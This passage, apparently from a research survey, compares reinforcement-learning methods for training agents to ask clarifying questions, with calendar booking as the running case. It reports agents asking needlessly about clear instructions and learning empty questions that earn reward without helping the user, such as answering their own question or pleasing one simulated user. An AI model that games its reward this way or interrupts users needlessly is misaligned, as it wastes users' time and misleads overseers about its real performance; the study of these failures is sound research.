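Zhao and colleagues also used IN3, but in a different format, so their rows aren't directly comparable with the CLEAT row. Their percentages fit a test with only 8 clear instructions and 17 vague ones. If the test was that size, the model went from asking about none of the clear instructions to asking about three. Zhao and colleagues attribute this increase to a cautious bias that developers can adjust. One would also expect it from their reward, which heavily penalizes answering early.

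Clear questions are much more common than ambiguous ones, so CIGAsk's 26.0% rate of asking for clarification on clear questions adds up to many unnecessary requests. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, about 61% of the agent's clarification requests were unnecessary. With Gemma, the figure was about 17%. The researchers used the same rewards for both models, so developers can't assume that settings that work for one model will produce the same behavior in another.

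The main results for SpeakRL and the τ-Bench clarifier don't show how often the agents asked about clear instructions. The shorter conversations in SpeakRL and the small number of questions on τ-Bench are some evidence against constant questioning, but nearly all the tasks in both left something for the agent to find out. In the τ-Bench experiments, the agents that received complete instructions had no clarifier, so the results don't show whether it would have interrupted them.

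The opposite failure, never asking, can occur when a model rarely or never asks at the start of reinforcement learning, because it can learn that questions raise its reward only if it sometimes asks one. After learning from about 1,300 example conversations, but before reinforcement learning, the CIGAsk models asked no questions in the test. CIGAsk has the model attempt each instruction five times and compares the rewards. If a model asks in 1% of attempts, all five attempts will lack a question for about 95% of instructions. Those five attempts all receive the same penalty for not asking, so comparing them gives the model nothing to learn from.

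CIGAsk got past this stage, presumably because the rare questions received much higher rewards than the guesses. CLEAT starts some continuations with a question, so training doesn't depend on the model happening to ask one. This seems the safer way to begin with a calendar agent that almost never asks about "next Friday".

### Questions that earn reward without helping

An agent may also learn to ask questions that score well but don't help the user. The τ-Bench clarifier asked general questions of this kind until the researchers made its simulated user stricter. CIGAsk's simulated user is also strict, and it responds to vague questions by asking what the agent needs to know.

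CIGAsk reports two other kinds of empty question. Sometimes the model answered its own question without waiting for the user, and sometimes it only restated the request. CIGAsk deducts 0.3 for a malformed question. Removing the ambiguity term roughly doubled the share of questions that failed in these ways.

Judging the wording of a question seems the weakest safeguard. The τ-Bench researchers also trained a clarifier using a language model's rating of each question as the reward. On shop tasks, like those in the training data, it did as well as the clarifier trained on information gain, with 18.3% success. On airline tasks, success was 8.0%, compared with 17.3% for the other clarifier and 14.3% with no clarifier. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference amounts to a few bookings, but the drop suggests that the benefit of training on ratings didn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks.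 SpeakRL got good results from a similar rating, but tested it only on the kind of booking it had trained on.

Comparing results with and without the question, as CLEAT does, is the most direct way to avoid rewarding the agent for a polished question that leaves the booking unchanged. It also takes the most computation and requires returning to the same moment with the same user intention. This is possible in a simulation but not with a live user, who has already heard the first question.

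### Learning to please one simulated user

All five designs train agents on simulated users, so an agent may learn patterns specific to one program. In AskBench, the same language model plays the user, gives the rewards and scores the final test. Zhao and colleagues checked some of its decisions about final answers with other models and found them stable, but they didn't check the rewards for individual questions this way. In SpeakRL, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, played the user and, by default, rated the questions. If that model favors a certain kind of question, the agent would learn to ask it and would score higher on the test for doing so.

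The CIGAsk researchers tested this dependence by replacing GPT-4o, their usual simulated user, with two smaller models:

| Simulated user | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 22.0% | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.2% | 13.0% | 0.677 |

The 7-billion-parameter simulated user worked nearly as well as GPT-4o. The smallest one's replies seldom matched its hidden intention, so a good clarifying question often earned little or no reward, and the agent asked for clarification on barely half as many ambiguous questions.

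So a simulated user has to answer truthfully, but it doesn't have to be a leading model. Prepared answers would ensure truthfulness in most calendar cases. None of these results show how the trained agents would cope with someone who replies "the usual one" or doesn't reply at all.

### Training on calendars

Reinforcement learning has already improved one kind of calendar decision. *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose between overlapping meetings. Its simulated users were office workers and researchers, each with a year of appointments and hidden priorities, such as putting deadlines before routine meetings. In each round the agent sees up to five conflicting events, accepts one and declines the rest. It is then told which one the user would have chosen.

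The agent keeps notes on the user's apparent priorities. It is rewarded for giving a valid reply, making the right choice, ranking the right event highly, and using the notes. Using the notes counts for more early in the year, and the ranking counts for more later.

Over 104 decisions per user, Qwen3-4B's error rate fell from 45% before training to 12% after. Ordinary training on examples reduced it to 27%, and GPT-5 had an error rate of 35% without special training. The trained agent also improved during the year, making 76% fewer errors in the last quarter of the decisions than in the first.

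The agent in Li and colleagues' PEARL can't ask the user anything, so the paper doesn't show how to train an agent to ask good questions. It does suggest that learning a user's preferences can make some questions unnecessary. An agent that has learned that a user always gives times in London time no longer needs to ask which time zone they mean. But PEARL's agent finds out after every decision whether it was right. A calendar agent that books the wrong Friday may never find out, and could add the mistake to its notes as a preference.

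None of these six projects trains an agent to recognize times with two meanings, such as a repeated 1:30 or "next weekend". CIGAsk comes closest, because many of its training questions leave out a year or a period. Some of that learning carried over to general-knowledge tests. When a user asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", the model asked which year they meant. It asked for clarification on only 5.6% to 9.4% of the questions in those tests, so it hadn't learned to ask for dates everywhere. Still, a missing year is easier to notice than the ambiguity in a phrase like "next Friday", which looks complete.

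A reward for calendar cases could subtract the minutes lost to questions and wrong bookings, as the proposed test does. The agent would then have a reason to treat a meeting and a laundry reminder differently, as long as the instruction or calendar shows which kind of event it is. If training used the same penalty for every error, the agent would learn to ignore that information.

The agent should use ordinary code for time conversions during training as well as afterwards. Otherwise its arithmetic will affect what it learns about asking. Suppose it enters the correct time in only a share s of cases, even when it knows exactly what the user meant. Asking then pays off only when

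s(1 − p)(1 + L) > c

In the "next weekend" example, the left side falls from 0.58 to 0.17 if s is 0.3. An agent that miscalculates at that rate would learn to stop asking, because the answers wouldn't prevent wrong bookings.

Trainers also need to vary the dates and places, as in the test set. In 2027 New York's clocks go back on 7 November, so an agent that memorized 1 November would ask needlessly on the 1st and guess on the 7th.
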